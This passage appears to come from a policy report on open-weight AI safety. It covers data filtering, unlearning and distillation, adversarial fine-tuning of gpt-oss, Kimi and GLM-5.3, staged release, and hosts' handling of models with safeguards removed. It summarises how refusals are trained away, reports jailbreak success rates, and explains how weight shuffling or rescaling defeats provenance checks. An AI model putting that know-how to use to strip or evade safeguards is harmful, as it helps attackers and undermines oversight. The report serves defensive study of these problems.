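| Strong | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

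Scores on the full WMDP-Bio test overstate what the filtered models knew, because a model can often guess the answers without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made a version of the test without the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly.

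In another version, the model estimates how likely each of the four answers is without seeing the others, and the most likely one counts as its choice. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on this version.

These shortcuts affect other studies too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72% on all the questions but 46% when it rated the answers separately. Some of the rise in WMDP-Bio scores after relearning may therefore come from better guessing.

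A filtered model might also score badly because its training data contained fewer multiple-choice questions about science. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both scores rose by about 2 points and the gap of roughly 10 points remained, so the filtered model probably did lack the knowledge.

### How much fine-tuning the models withstood

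O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on research papers close to the unwanted topics, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They compared filtering with circuit breakers, both alone and combined with latent adversarial training. The filtered models were the most resistant in every tampering test except an attack on internal activations. That attack raised multiple-choice scores but failed when the models rated each answer separately, so the models may have learned to guess better.

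The filtered models were resistant only relative to the other models. They could still learn from the papers, but much more slowly than the other models recovered what their safeguards had suppressed.

Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly made circuit breakers stop working. This helps a clinic that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own notes, because the training can't accidentally restore knowledge the model never had. Notes about a filtered subject could still teach the model something new.

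Even the longest attack would cost only about $70 in computing, at the $2 per processor hour assumed earlier. It took about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor hours, compared with about 15,600 to pretrain one of the models. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting good training data to be a greater obstacle than computing, and suggest that assembling it might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help.

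The models were also weak by current standards, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters, is more than 400 times as large. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. A capable model might also infer some of the missing knowledge from harmless text that the filter let through.

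### A less encouraging test

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that filtering alone gave much less protection. Glarou and Jaggi trained models with between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters and filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They then fine-tuned each model on medical research papers until it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

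| Method | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, 100,000 tokens is about 0.0005% of its pretraining text. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.055%, a share roughly a hundred times as large.

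The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, without learning the facts needed for an exam. The unfiltered models were also small and briefly trained, so matching them was not hard. Glarou and Jaggi also let the attacker use whichever training settings worked fastest on each model. Their figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much training it takes to teach a filtered model a dangerous subject, but it does show that the amount can be small.

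The suppression in the last row is Glarou and Jaggi's own addition. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents that the filter removed. Gradient ascent tends to make a finished model produce gibberish, but here ordinary training resumes after each ascent step and may repair the damage. At the largest size, suppression multiplied the fine-tuning needed by 20, with almost no effect on how well the model predicted general text. Adding RMU after pretraining multiplied the fine-tuning needed by only 1.5.

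Even so, 2.09 million tokens is a small amount, and every model reached the unfiltered level during the attacks. When the researchers continued the attack on the two largest sizes, suppression lost its lead over token filtering on medical questions. They also tried a variant in which the two kinds of training shared some running statistics. This variant's medical knowledge looked far worse before tampering, but nearly all the extra loss disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

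*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) introduces token filtering, which hides the unwanted words in a document and keeps the rest, so the model loses less of the harmless material. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines how durable filtering is in models trained on proteins instead of ordinary text.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by teaching their models false biology. They had a language model rewrite research papers with invented facts, then added the rewritten papers to the last stage of training. This made the models slightly slower to learn the real material on one test but often raised their WMDP-Bio scores, perhaps because text that sounded like biology helped them guess.

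### Dangerous information in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it while it is running. A user can paste a research paper into the prompt or let the model find it with a search engine.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions made from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breakers, which disrupt how a model processes the subject wherever the information comes from, largely prevented this. But all the defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstract.

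It is not clear how much this helps an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the information with a search tool could read it themselves. The questions were also easy for a non-expert with the abstract in front of them, so the test shows only that the models could read a passage and pick out the answer. It didn't measure whether they could combine several difficult papers into something usable, which would be more serious help. A larger model with strong general reasoning would probably be better at that, even if its developer had filtered the subject out of its training data.

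The same weakness can benefit legitimate users. A virology laboratory could give a filtered model the relevant papers, and a company that runs a closed model could give only trusted customers access to a library of sensitive documents.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering seems to work better for bodies of technical knowledge than for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. Pratyush Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, some on data without toxic and harmful text. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked these models, the one trained on filtered data was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was much easier to manipulate with a prompt containing examples of compliance.

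O'Brien and colleagues suggest that technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, so a filter can remove most of it. A model doesn't need rare facts to be rude or obliging, and can learn either tendency from a few examples. Maini and colleagues had suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour in order to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this could be true of tendencies but not of scientific facts.

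This explanation is still a hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes from small models. Casper and colleagues also report failures in filtering scientific knowledge, including on narrow topics within a science and in OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss. They suspect that details of the filter matter, but developers rarely publish how much they removed or how much computing the filtering used. A failed filter can also waste a long training run, because the developer may not discover the problem until the end.

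### Training a fresh model to copy an unlearned one

A developer who has already trained a model would have to retrain it from scratch to filter its training data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to match the durability of data filtering with less compute.

They began by asking whether perfect behaviour would be enough. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, which they called the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages. The training minimised

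Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the probability the oracle gives to each possible next token and q is the probability the copy gives it. The sum is zero when the two agree exactly, and in this experiment it came close to zero.

The copy now behaved as if it had never learned Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned it on Korean text, it relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. They also trained a second copy, starting from random weights. It behaved like the first but learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. They found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division.

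In terms of the earlier gate example, the bilingual model can match the oracle just by closing the gate and leaving the ability intact, while nothing in the training would lead a fresh model to develop the ability. The result also agrees with what Kodama and colleagues found in small networks, where only distillation removed the encoding of the unwanted pattern.

In practice a developer doesn't have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model instead. They tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, and trained a new student model to copy each resulting model. The students were much harder to retrain than the unlearned models, and some were nearly as hard to retrain as a model trained on filtered data.

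The student's resistance depended on how well the model it copied had been unlearned. In the arithmetic test, the best unlearning method left the model 80% accurate at addition and subtraction and 1.3% accurate at multiplication and division, while RMU left it at 62% and 6.8%. The student that copied the RMU model was less resistant than the student that copied the best method's model, but more resistant than the RMU model itself.

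### What distillation costs

Training a fresh student means paying for much of pretraining again. Lee and colleagues reduced the cost by damaging the unlearned model instead of discarding it, then repairing the damage by distillation. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, α is between 0 and 1, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0 the student starts as the unlearned model, and with α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 2 shrinks to 0.8, plus a little noise. More damage made the student harder to retrain but took longer to repair.

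At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computation as the retraining. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking every document. If UNDO needed the same share of retraining computation for the larger gpt-oss model, it would cost $2.5 million to $3.4 million at the price assumed earlier, far more than an ordinary post-hoc edit. However, many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and they could add an unlearning step first at little extra cost.

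The results were weaker in a more realistic test. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, and attacked it in seven ways. The model resisted relearning the WMDP biology and cybersecurity material better than models treated with unlearning alone. But its score on general knowledge questions fell by nearly 5%, and some other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and usefulness. The researchers think the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as pretraining.

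English and Korean are also easier to separate than dangerous and harmless biology. A student model could copy its teacher's English almost perfectly without learning any Korean, but it could not learn to explain how vaccines work without learning a good deal about viruses.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model whose training had left out material about cyberattacks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

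| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor, K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

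Moonshot had the limited aim of not publishing weights that would extend what models can do in cyberattacks, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a Reuters report. By Moonshot's own figures, it succeeded, because the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released one does not. An attacker can still use DeepSeek's model, or K3.1 Pro itself.

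K3.1 Pro differs from the models in *Deep Ignorance* because Moonshot built it by training K3 further. The company removed material from the training text and the trial-and-error exercises, but this could not remove anything K3 had already learned. The joint British and American assessment published by NIST found that K3 had considerable ability. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 out of 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

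K3's training data may have lacked some material for another reason. An American official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, whose filters block advanced requests about hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain why K3 was weaker at hacking than at other tasks. If so, K3 would be an accidental example of what Lee and colleagues did on purpose, since it couldn't copy answers that Claude never gave. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the scores of K3.1 Pro show that a weak start did not prevent rapid improvement.

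Nobody appears to have published a test of how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the missing 9.5 points. It may be fairly easy, because the model already solves most of the tasks and material about software flaws is easier to find than material about biological weapons. But fine-tuning a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters takes a lot of hardware, and good practice exercises take skill to build. A proper test would apply the same further training to the released model and the uncut version, to separate recovery of the missing skill from ordinary improvement.

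### Abilities that serve both attack and defence

Filtering harms useful abilities most when they are close to the unwanted one. Glarou and Jaggi measured each model's loss on test questions, which is higher when the model gives the correct answers a lower probability. In the largest model, filtering out medicine raised the loss by 1.27 on medical questions and 0.03 on general ones. It also raised the loss by 0.44 on biology questions, about a third as much as on medical ones, although the filter did not target biology.

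Hacking is even harder to separate from useful work. A security team looks for the same flaws as an intruder, and has to show that a flaw is dangerous to get it fixed quickly. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between offensive hacking and defensive security among the open questions about filtering. The small effect of Moonshot's cuts suggests that much of the model's hacking ability came from elsewhere, probably from general training in programming and in carrying out long tasks. Filtering out that material too would leave the model bad at programming.

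Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro remains a strong model after the cuts. It scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This comparison doesn't show how much the cuts affected its performance, because that would require the uncut version's score on the same test.

The company also argues that open models help defenders, because more organisations can use them to check their own software. On that view, the cuts made the model less useful to defenders as well as attackers, and by the same amount. A biologist can partly offset a filter by putting the missing papers in the prompt. But skill at finding software flaws comes largely from practice, so a security team, like an attacker, would probably have to train the model further to restore it.

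## How should a developer decide whether to release weights?

A determined attacker can remove nearly every safety edit that researchers have tested. Many researchers therefore argue that a developer should judge an open-weight model by what it can do without its safeguards. Tests of the released version still matter because most people will use that version, but they provide little evidence of what the model could do after an attacker modifies it.

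In the notation used earlier, M is the released model and T(M) is the model after a modification T. If C is a score for some dangerous ability, the developer needs to estimate

the highest C(T(M)) over every modification T that an attacker could afford

This figure can't be lower than the released model's own score, because leaving the model unchanged counts as a modification. Testers can try only some of the other modifications, so the highest score they find may understate the figure.

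Casper and colleagues call tests of this kind necessary, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also recommends them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological risks, includes performance after adversarial fine-tuning among the things to check before release. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI go further and would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

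### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published a detailed test of this kind when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) addresses whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

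In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train an equivalent model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to 0% and could leave its general abilities intact. Then they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking.

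Testing a released model can greatly understate what it can do after fine-tuning. In one case, the released model scored zero on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above the expert level of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that skill.

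Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned biology version with o3, then a leading closed model from OpenAI. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of their four biology tests and lower on the other three. On other tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two were about equal on average. The biology version was generally the best of the open models, but by small margins. On the SecureBio tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

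Fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss's hacking, and no version of the model beat o3. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not improve its results. Most of its failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early. In simulated networks, every model failed every task unless the testers gave it hints.

The study also examined OpenAI's attempt to limit biology knowledge during pretraining. Besides filtering out hazardous material, the company had roughly halved several collections of biology text. This reduction seems not to have worked, because gpt-oss was no worse at biology than o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without it. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may likewise gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology, but they did not test this by putting the missing documents back. Halving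 some collections is also a milder step than dropping every flagged document, which O'Brien and colleagues did in their more successful experiment.

### From "little added risk" to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned models had not reached High capability in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing the weights would add only a small risk, and they say their results contributed to the decision to do so.

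OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models that it had not fine-tuned for harm. The comparison was cautious in this respect, because it probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring because OpenAI could monitor people who used o3, ban them or withdraw the model, and it could do none of this with gpt-oss. A similar score can therefore mean a greater risk when the weights are open. Some tests also showed thin margins. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss was 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological know-how. The best models were within five points of estimated expert performance.

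Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the model's full potential. Their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and some test results were noisy. Still, they ran a serious attack on their own model before release and published the results for outsiders to check.

### Which later releases report such tests?

Thinking Machines, an American company, reported a similar test for Inkling and Inkling-Small, the two open-weight models it released in 2026. It published Inkling's weights first and held back Inkling-Small's until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

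Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. The company concluded that these versions gave no help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats beyond what existing open models already give. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release. But the company describes training only for compliance, whereas OpenAI also trained for dangerous skills. It also reports no scores, so readers can't tell how close the comparison was.

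Z.ai, which announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, had the model evaluated by vetted security partners before publishing the weights. In a framework they wrote together, Z.ai and Concordia AI call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for open releases, but Z.ai's account of the GLM-5.3 release does not mention any.

### The government evaluation of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, UK AISI / CAISI published their joint assessment of its hacking ability. (CAISI is the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

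K3 was the strongest open model in the comparison, but it was well behind the best closed models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 did not achieve the test's most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in 20 on average.

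K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for two of the closed models. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institutes concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it a way in.

The testers had to switch off the safeguards around the American models to measure their full ability, but K3 attempted offensive work with its safeguards in place. Further training in hacking might have made K3 even more capable, but the institutes did not report a fine-tuning test.

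Moonshot released the weights after the assessment, TechInformed reports. The assessment had described what K3 could do without recommending for or against its release, so Moonshot did not overrule official advice. But this case shows that a public finding of weak safeguards does not by itself delay a release.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Marginal risk is the harm a release would add beyond what people can already do with existing tools. For example, if a dozen freely available models can already write a convincing scam message, withholding one more would do little to stop scammers and would deprive honest users of a model.

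The trouble is that each release becomes an existing tool for the next comparison. Suppose developers agree to release any model that is no more than 5 points better than the best open one on a test of dangerous ability. If B is the best score today, the best score after n releases could be as high as

B + 5n

After ten releases, open models could be 50 points more capable, and every developer would have kept to the rule.

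Hacking scores in the summer of 2026 followed this pattern, with larger steps. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.3 from the model card. Z.ai scored GLM-5.2 at 24.4%, almost the same as the government testers found, so the two sources' scores are probably comparable.

| Model | Announced | ExploitBench score | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 24% | – |
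| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32% | 8 points |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 54% | 22 points |

Without K3, GLM-5.3 would have been 30 points ahead of the best open model. K3's release reduced that lead to 22 points, but GLM-5.3 was just as capable as before.

Test scores also leave out some of what a release adds, because a model can make an attack cheaper without making a new one possible. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared prices on hacking tasks that two models could both solve every time. The average task cost $12.50 with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, as well as whether it had new ones.

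Developers can limit the upward drift by comparing each model with a fixed starting point, or by setting a maximum level of ability for open models. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend looking at absolute risk as well as marginal risk, and developers who follow the framework would review the cumulative trend. Neither measure is easy to turn into an estimate of harm. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

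### The case for release

Open weights have benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. A hospital can run the model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. A company can build a product on it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it. Communities can adapt it to languages that have too few paying customers to interest a large developer.

Openness also helps researchers find weaknesses. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is because they could study open weights directly. Some of those weaknesses also affect closed models, so withholding all weights would have left them hidden and unfixed.

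Another reason to release weights is to limit the concentration of power. If only a few companies in a few countries can run the best models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price. Open weights let others compete with those companies and check their claims.

Supporters of release argue that open weights also help defenders. Security teams can search their own software for flaws without sending the code to anyone, and adapt a model to the systems they protect. Even Anthropic, which sells closed models and has criticised GLM-5.3, accepts that the model's abilities can help defenders.

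These arguments are strong for most models but weaker for a model with exceptional dangerous abilities, because many of the benefits don't depend on those abilities. For example, a clinic that uses a model to take notes doesn't need it to write exploits. Defenders also have to fix a flaw and get everyone to install the fix, while an attacker can immediately exploit the flaw against anyone who hasn't installed it.

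### The case for a capability threshold

People who would withhold models above some level of ability argue mainly that a release can't be reversed. If a developer is unsure whether a model would enable a serious attack, waiting leaves them free to release it later or keep withholding it.

The framework sorts models into three zones. A model in the green zone is safe enough to release even if someone fine-tunes it maliciously. A model in the yellow zone needs a restricted or gradual release, and the developer suspends release of a model in the red zone. To place a model, the developer considers its abilities, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model that is too dangerous to release this year could therefore be acceptable in three years, if software is better protected or companies that make DNA check orders more reliably.

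This explains why a threshold should move, but not where a developer should set it. The framework calls for an overall judgment rather than a numerical formula, so two developers could apply it honestly and reach opposite conclusions. According to the framework, nobody has yet set out thresholds specific to open weights.

Critics can also object that withholding a model achieves little if a rival releases a comparable one. That is a good reason not to withhold a model when a comparable one is already public, but it doesn't justify releasing first. Releasing first creates the danger sooner and lets rivals cite a more capable public model to justify their own releases.

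### Releasing in stages

A developer has options between publishing the weights and keeping them private. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to open weights. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that in future, some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. A verified user could still leak a copy, which would be as irreversible as an open release.

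Thinking Machines would widen access in steps. Defenders could use a hosted model first, then the public could use it under monitoring, and the weights would be released last, if at all. It places hosted fine-tuning between these hosted stages and release. Customers train the model on their own data, but the weights stay on the company's servers, so the company can watch for misuse and revoke access. Customers get much of the flexibility of open weights, but not the privacy or independence. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial interest in this option.

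A developer could also publish most of a model and keep the part with dangerous abilities on a server. According to the framework, researchers have separated some abilities into parts that a developer could withhold, but only in small models. The more the published part depends on the server, the less the release differs from an ordinary hosted service.

Z.ai briefly tried a staged release with GLM-5.3. It delayed the weights by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the weights on August 28, 2026. A month later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The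 researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, and compared GLM-5.3 with Claude models that had Anthropic's safeguards in place.

In independent tests by Irregular, a security research firm, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the release lends credibility to both sides of the debate. Z.ai showed that an open developer could pause for safety, but the pause did not produce safeguards that held up in Anthropic's tests.

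### Is a temporary safeguard worth having?

A safety edit becomes easier to remove over time, because the edit doesn't change after release while attackers find better methods and computing gets cheaper. Suppose removing an edit costs $10,000 at release and cheaper computing halves that cost every year. After three years, removal would cost $1,250, even if nobody had found a better method. Pre-release tests also become outdated. Wallace and colleagues attacked gpt-oss with the methods available in 2025, but people can still modify it using methods developed in 2026.

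The reply is that even a temporary delay has value while defences improve. UK AISI estimated that the leading open models of mid-2026 were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Defenders can use that time to prepare. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with strong hacking abilities that it announced in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This gave defenders a head start on attackers, who did not yet have a comparable model, although someone still has to fix each flaw.

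Delaying a release can be better than releasing immediately if the harm it would cause is falling. Suppose a release would bring 10 units of benefit a month. It would also cause 16 units of harm in the first month, but this falls by 2 each month as defenders patch their systems. The net result would be −6, −4 and −2 in the first three months, zero in the fourth and positive after that. By waiting three months, the developer avoids a net loss of 12 units and still releases the model.

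The example assumes that defenders make progress during the wait. If they need the model to find the flaws, a developer who withholds it from everyone gains nothing, which is why staged release gives defenders access first. The value of a few months' delay also depends on the field. A company can patch software in days or weeks, but new vaccines and better controls on DNA orders take much longer.

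All this supports withholding the weights more than relying on a safety edit. A developer knows when it will publish the weights, but an edit can fail in the first week after release without anyone telling the developer.

### How much weight should a safety edit get?

The decision depends on the type of harm and on who modifies the model. The table gives rough judgments based on the tests in earlier sections.

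| Harm | Who modifies the model | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous replies in everyday use | Nobody | High | Good refusal training prevents most of them |
| Dangerous replies in everyday use | A clinic or company, without meaning to weaken refusal | Moderate | The loss ranges from slight to severe |
| Pictures of an erased celebrity | A hobbyist training on other pictures | High for UCE, low for ESD | Harmless training reversed ESD but not UCE |
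| Help with fraud or hacking | A determined attacker | Almost none | Tampering defeated every model in TamperBench |
| Help with biological weapons | A determined attacker | Almost none | Short retraining restores most unlearned knowledge |

For the last two rows, a developer should assume that the edit will fail and ask whether the release would still be acceptable. In the biology case, pretraining data filtering should count for more than unlearning, provided the developer has tested how quickly the model can learn the missing material.

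People who adapt a model also need to know what its safeguards can withstand. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that developers state on the model card whether fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards, whether they have confirmed this by testing, and how little training it takes. A clinic that read such a card would know to test its own version before using it with patients.

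## What can hosts, regulators and legislators do about modified models?

Many modified models already circulate, and no host or regulator can recall saved copies. Hosts can make these models harder to find, and criminal law can punish people who make or use them for certain purposes. But the rules for AI developers seldom apply to someone who cheaply removes a safeguard.

### Modified models in circulation

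In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, written for the newsletter Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Uploaders choose the tags themselves, and several entries may be versions of one model in different sizes. The count also leaves out modified models that nobody tagged. It measures availability and doesn't show how many people downloaded the models or what they did with them.

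Stokel-Walker argues that the danger is not hypothetical, citing Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. That test shows what someone could do with a modified copy, but not that anyone has done it. Some people want a model without refusals for lawful reasons, such as testing the security of their own network.

The evidence of actual harm is much stronger for sexual imagery of children, because making the imagery is itself a harm and, in Britain, a crime. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds such material online and works to remove it, identified 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The number of videos it found rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. These totals depend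 partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, as the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains for the videos, so they are a poor measure of the exact rate of growth.

Modified open models seem to be the main source of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that offenders prefer open models because they run offline and nobody moderates them. On one dark web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 modified models, including some that offenders had trained to reproduce the likenesses of identified victims. Members of some forums warned one another against hosted services, where a company might trace them.

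Even these figures don't measure how often safety edits fail, since offenders often add new abilities by training a model on new material.

Evidence about terrorism is harder to interpret. People planning real attacks have used AI tools, and in tests, models without safeguards comply with nearly all requests for help planning attacks. Neither fact shows how often attackers have used modified models, or whether they would have failed without them.

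### What a host can do

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals does not by itself show that it was designed for those purposes. In early October 2026, the company took down a modified model that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. The same uploader's page for another modified version of the same original stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading the model. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and not others.

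An uploader can easily avoid a rule about a model's purpose by rewriting the description and leaving the weights unchanged. A host could instead test each model's behavior, for example by sending it harmful requests and counting the refusals. But many ordinary base models would fail that test because nobody has trained them to refuse, so the host would still have to decide which failing models to remove.

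Removal works best when it is fast. Suppose 200 people a day download a modified model, and one in 500 later posts it somewhere else. Removing the model after ten days leaves 2,000 copies and about four expected reposts, while removing it after one day leaves 200 copies and 0.4 expected reposts. The host can't delete those copies, but it can stop supplying new ones to people who wouldn't look for the model elsewhere. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is a different matter.

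Gating requires users to log in, accept terms or identify themselves before downloading a model. It creates a record and probably discourages people who fear being traced, as the forum warnings suggest. However, anyone who passes the gate can share the file with people who have not. Small LoRA files are especially hard to contain. IWF notes that people can pass them on privately and use them with no connection to the site that first hosted them.

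### Tracing a model's ancestry from its weights

To enforce its rules, a host must be able to identify uploaded models. The simplest check computes a short code from the file and compares it with the codes of files already removed. This finds exact copies, but changing a single weight changes the code.

Comparing the weights themselves is more robust, because fine-tuning usually moves them only a little. Let w₀ be the list of weights in a known model and w the list in the upload. Their similarity is

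s = (w · w₀) / (‖w‖ ‖w₀‖)

Two large models trained separately from different random starting points usually have a similarity near 0, while a fine-tuned model's similarity to its parent is near 1. For example, if the parent's weights are (2, −1, 3) and the upload's are (2.1, −1, 2.9), their similarity s is 0.999. LoRA leaves another sign, because the difference between the two versions of a matrix is BA, which has at most r nonzero singular values. With r = 4, a matrix with 12,288 rows would differ from its parent in at most four independent directions.

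Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the simple comparison. The units in a layer have no natural order, so a modifier can shuffle them and rearrange the next layer to match without changing any output. If shuffling turns the upload's weights into (2.9, 2.1, −1), s falls to 0.05. An investigator can compare singular values instead, since shuffling leaves them unchanged. But a modifier could change those too by scaling one layer up and the next one down, as SpecDef does. Distilling the model into a fresh network would remove the link between the weights entirely, but it would require far more resources.

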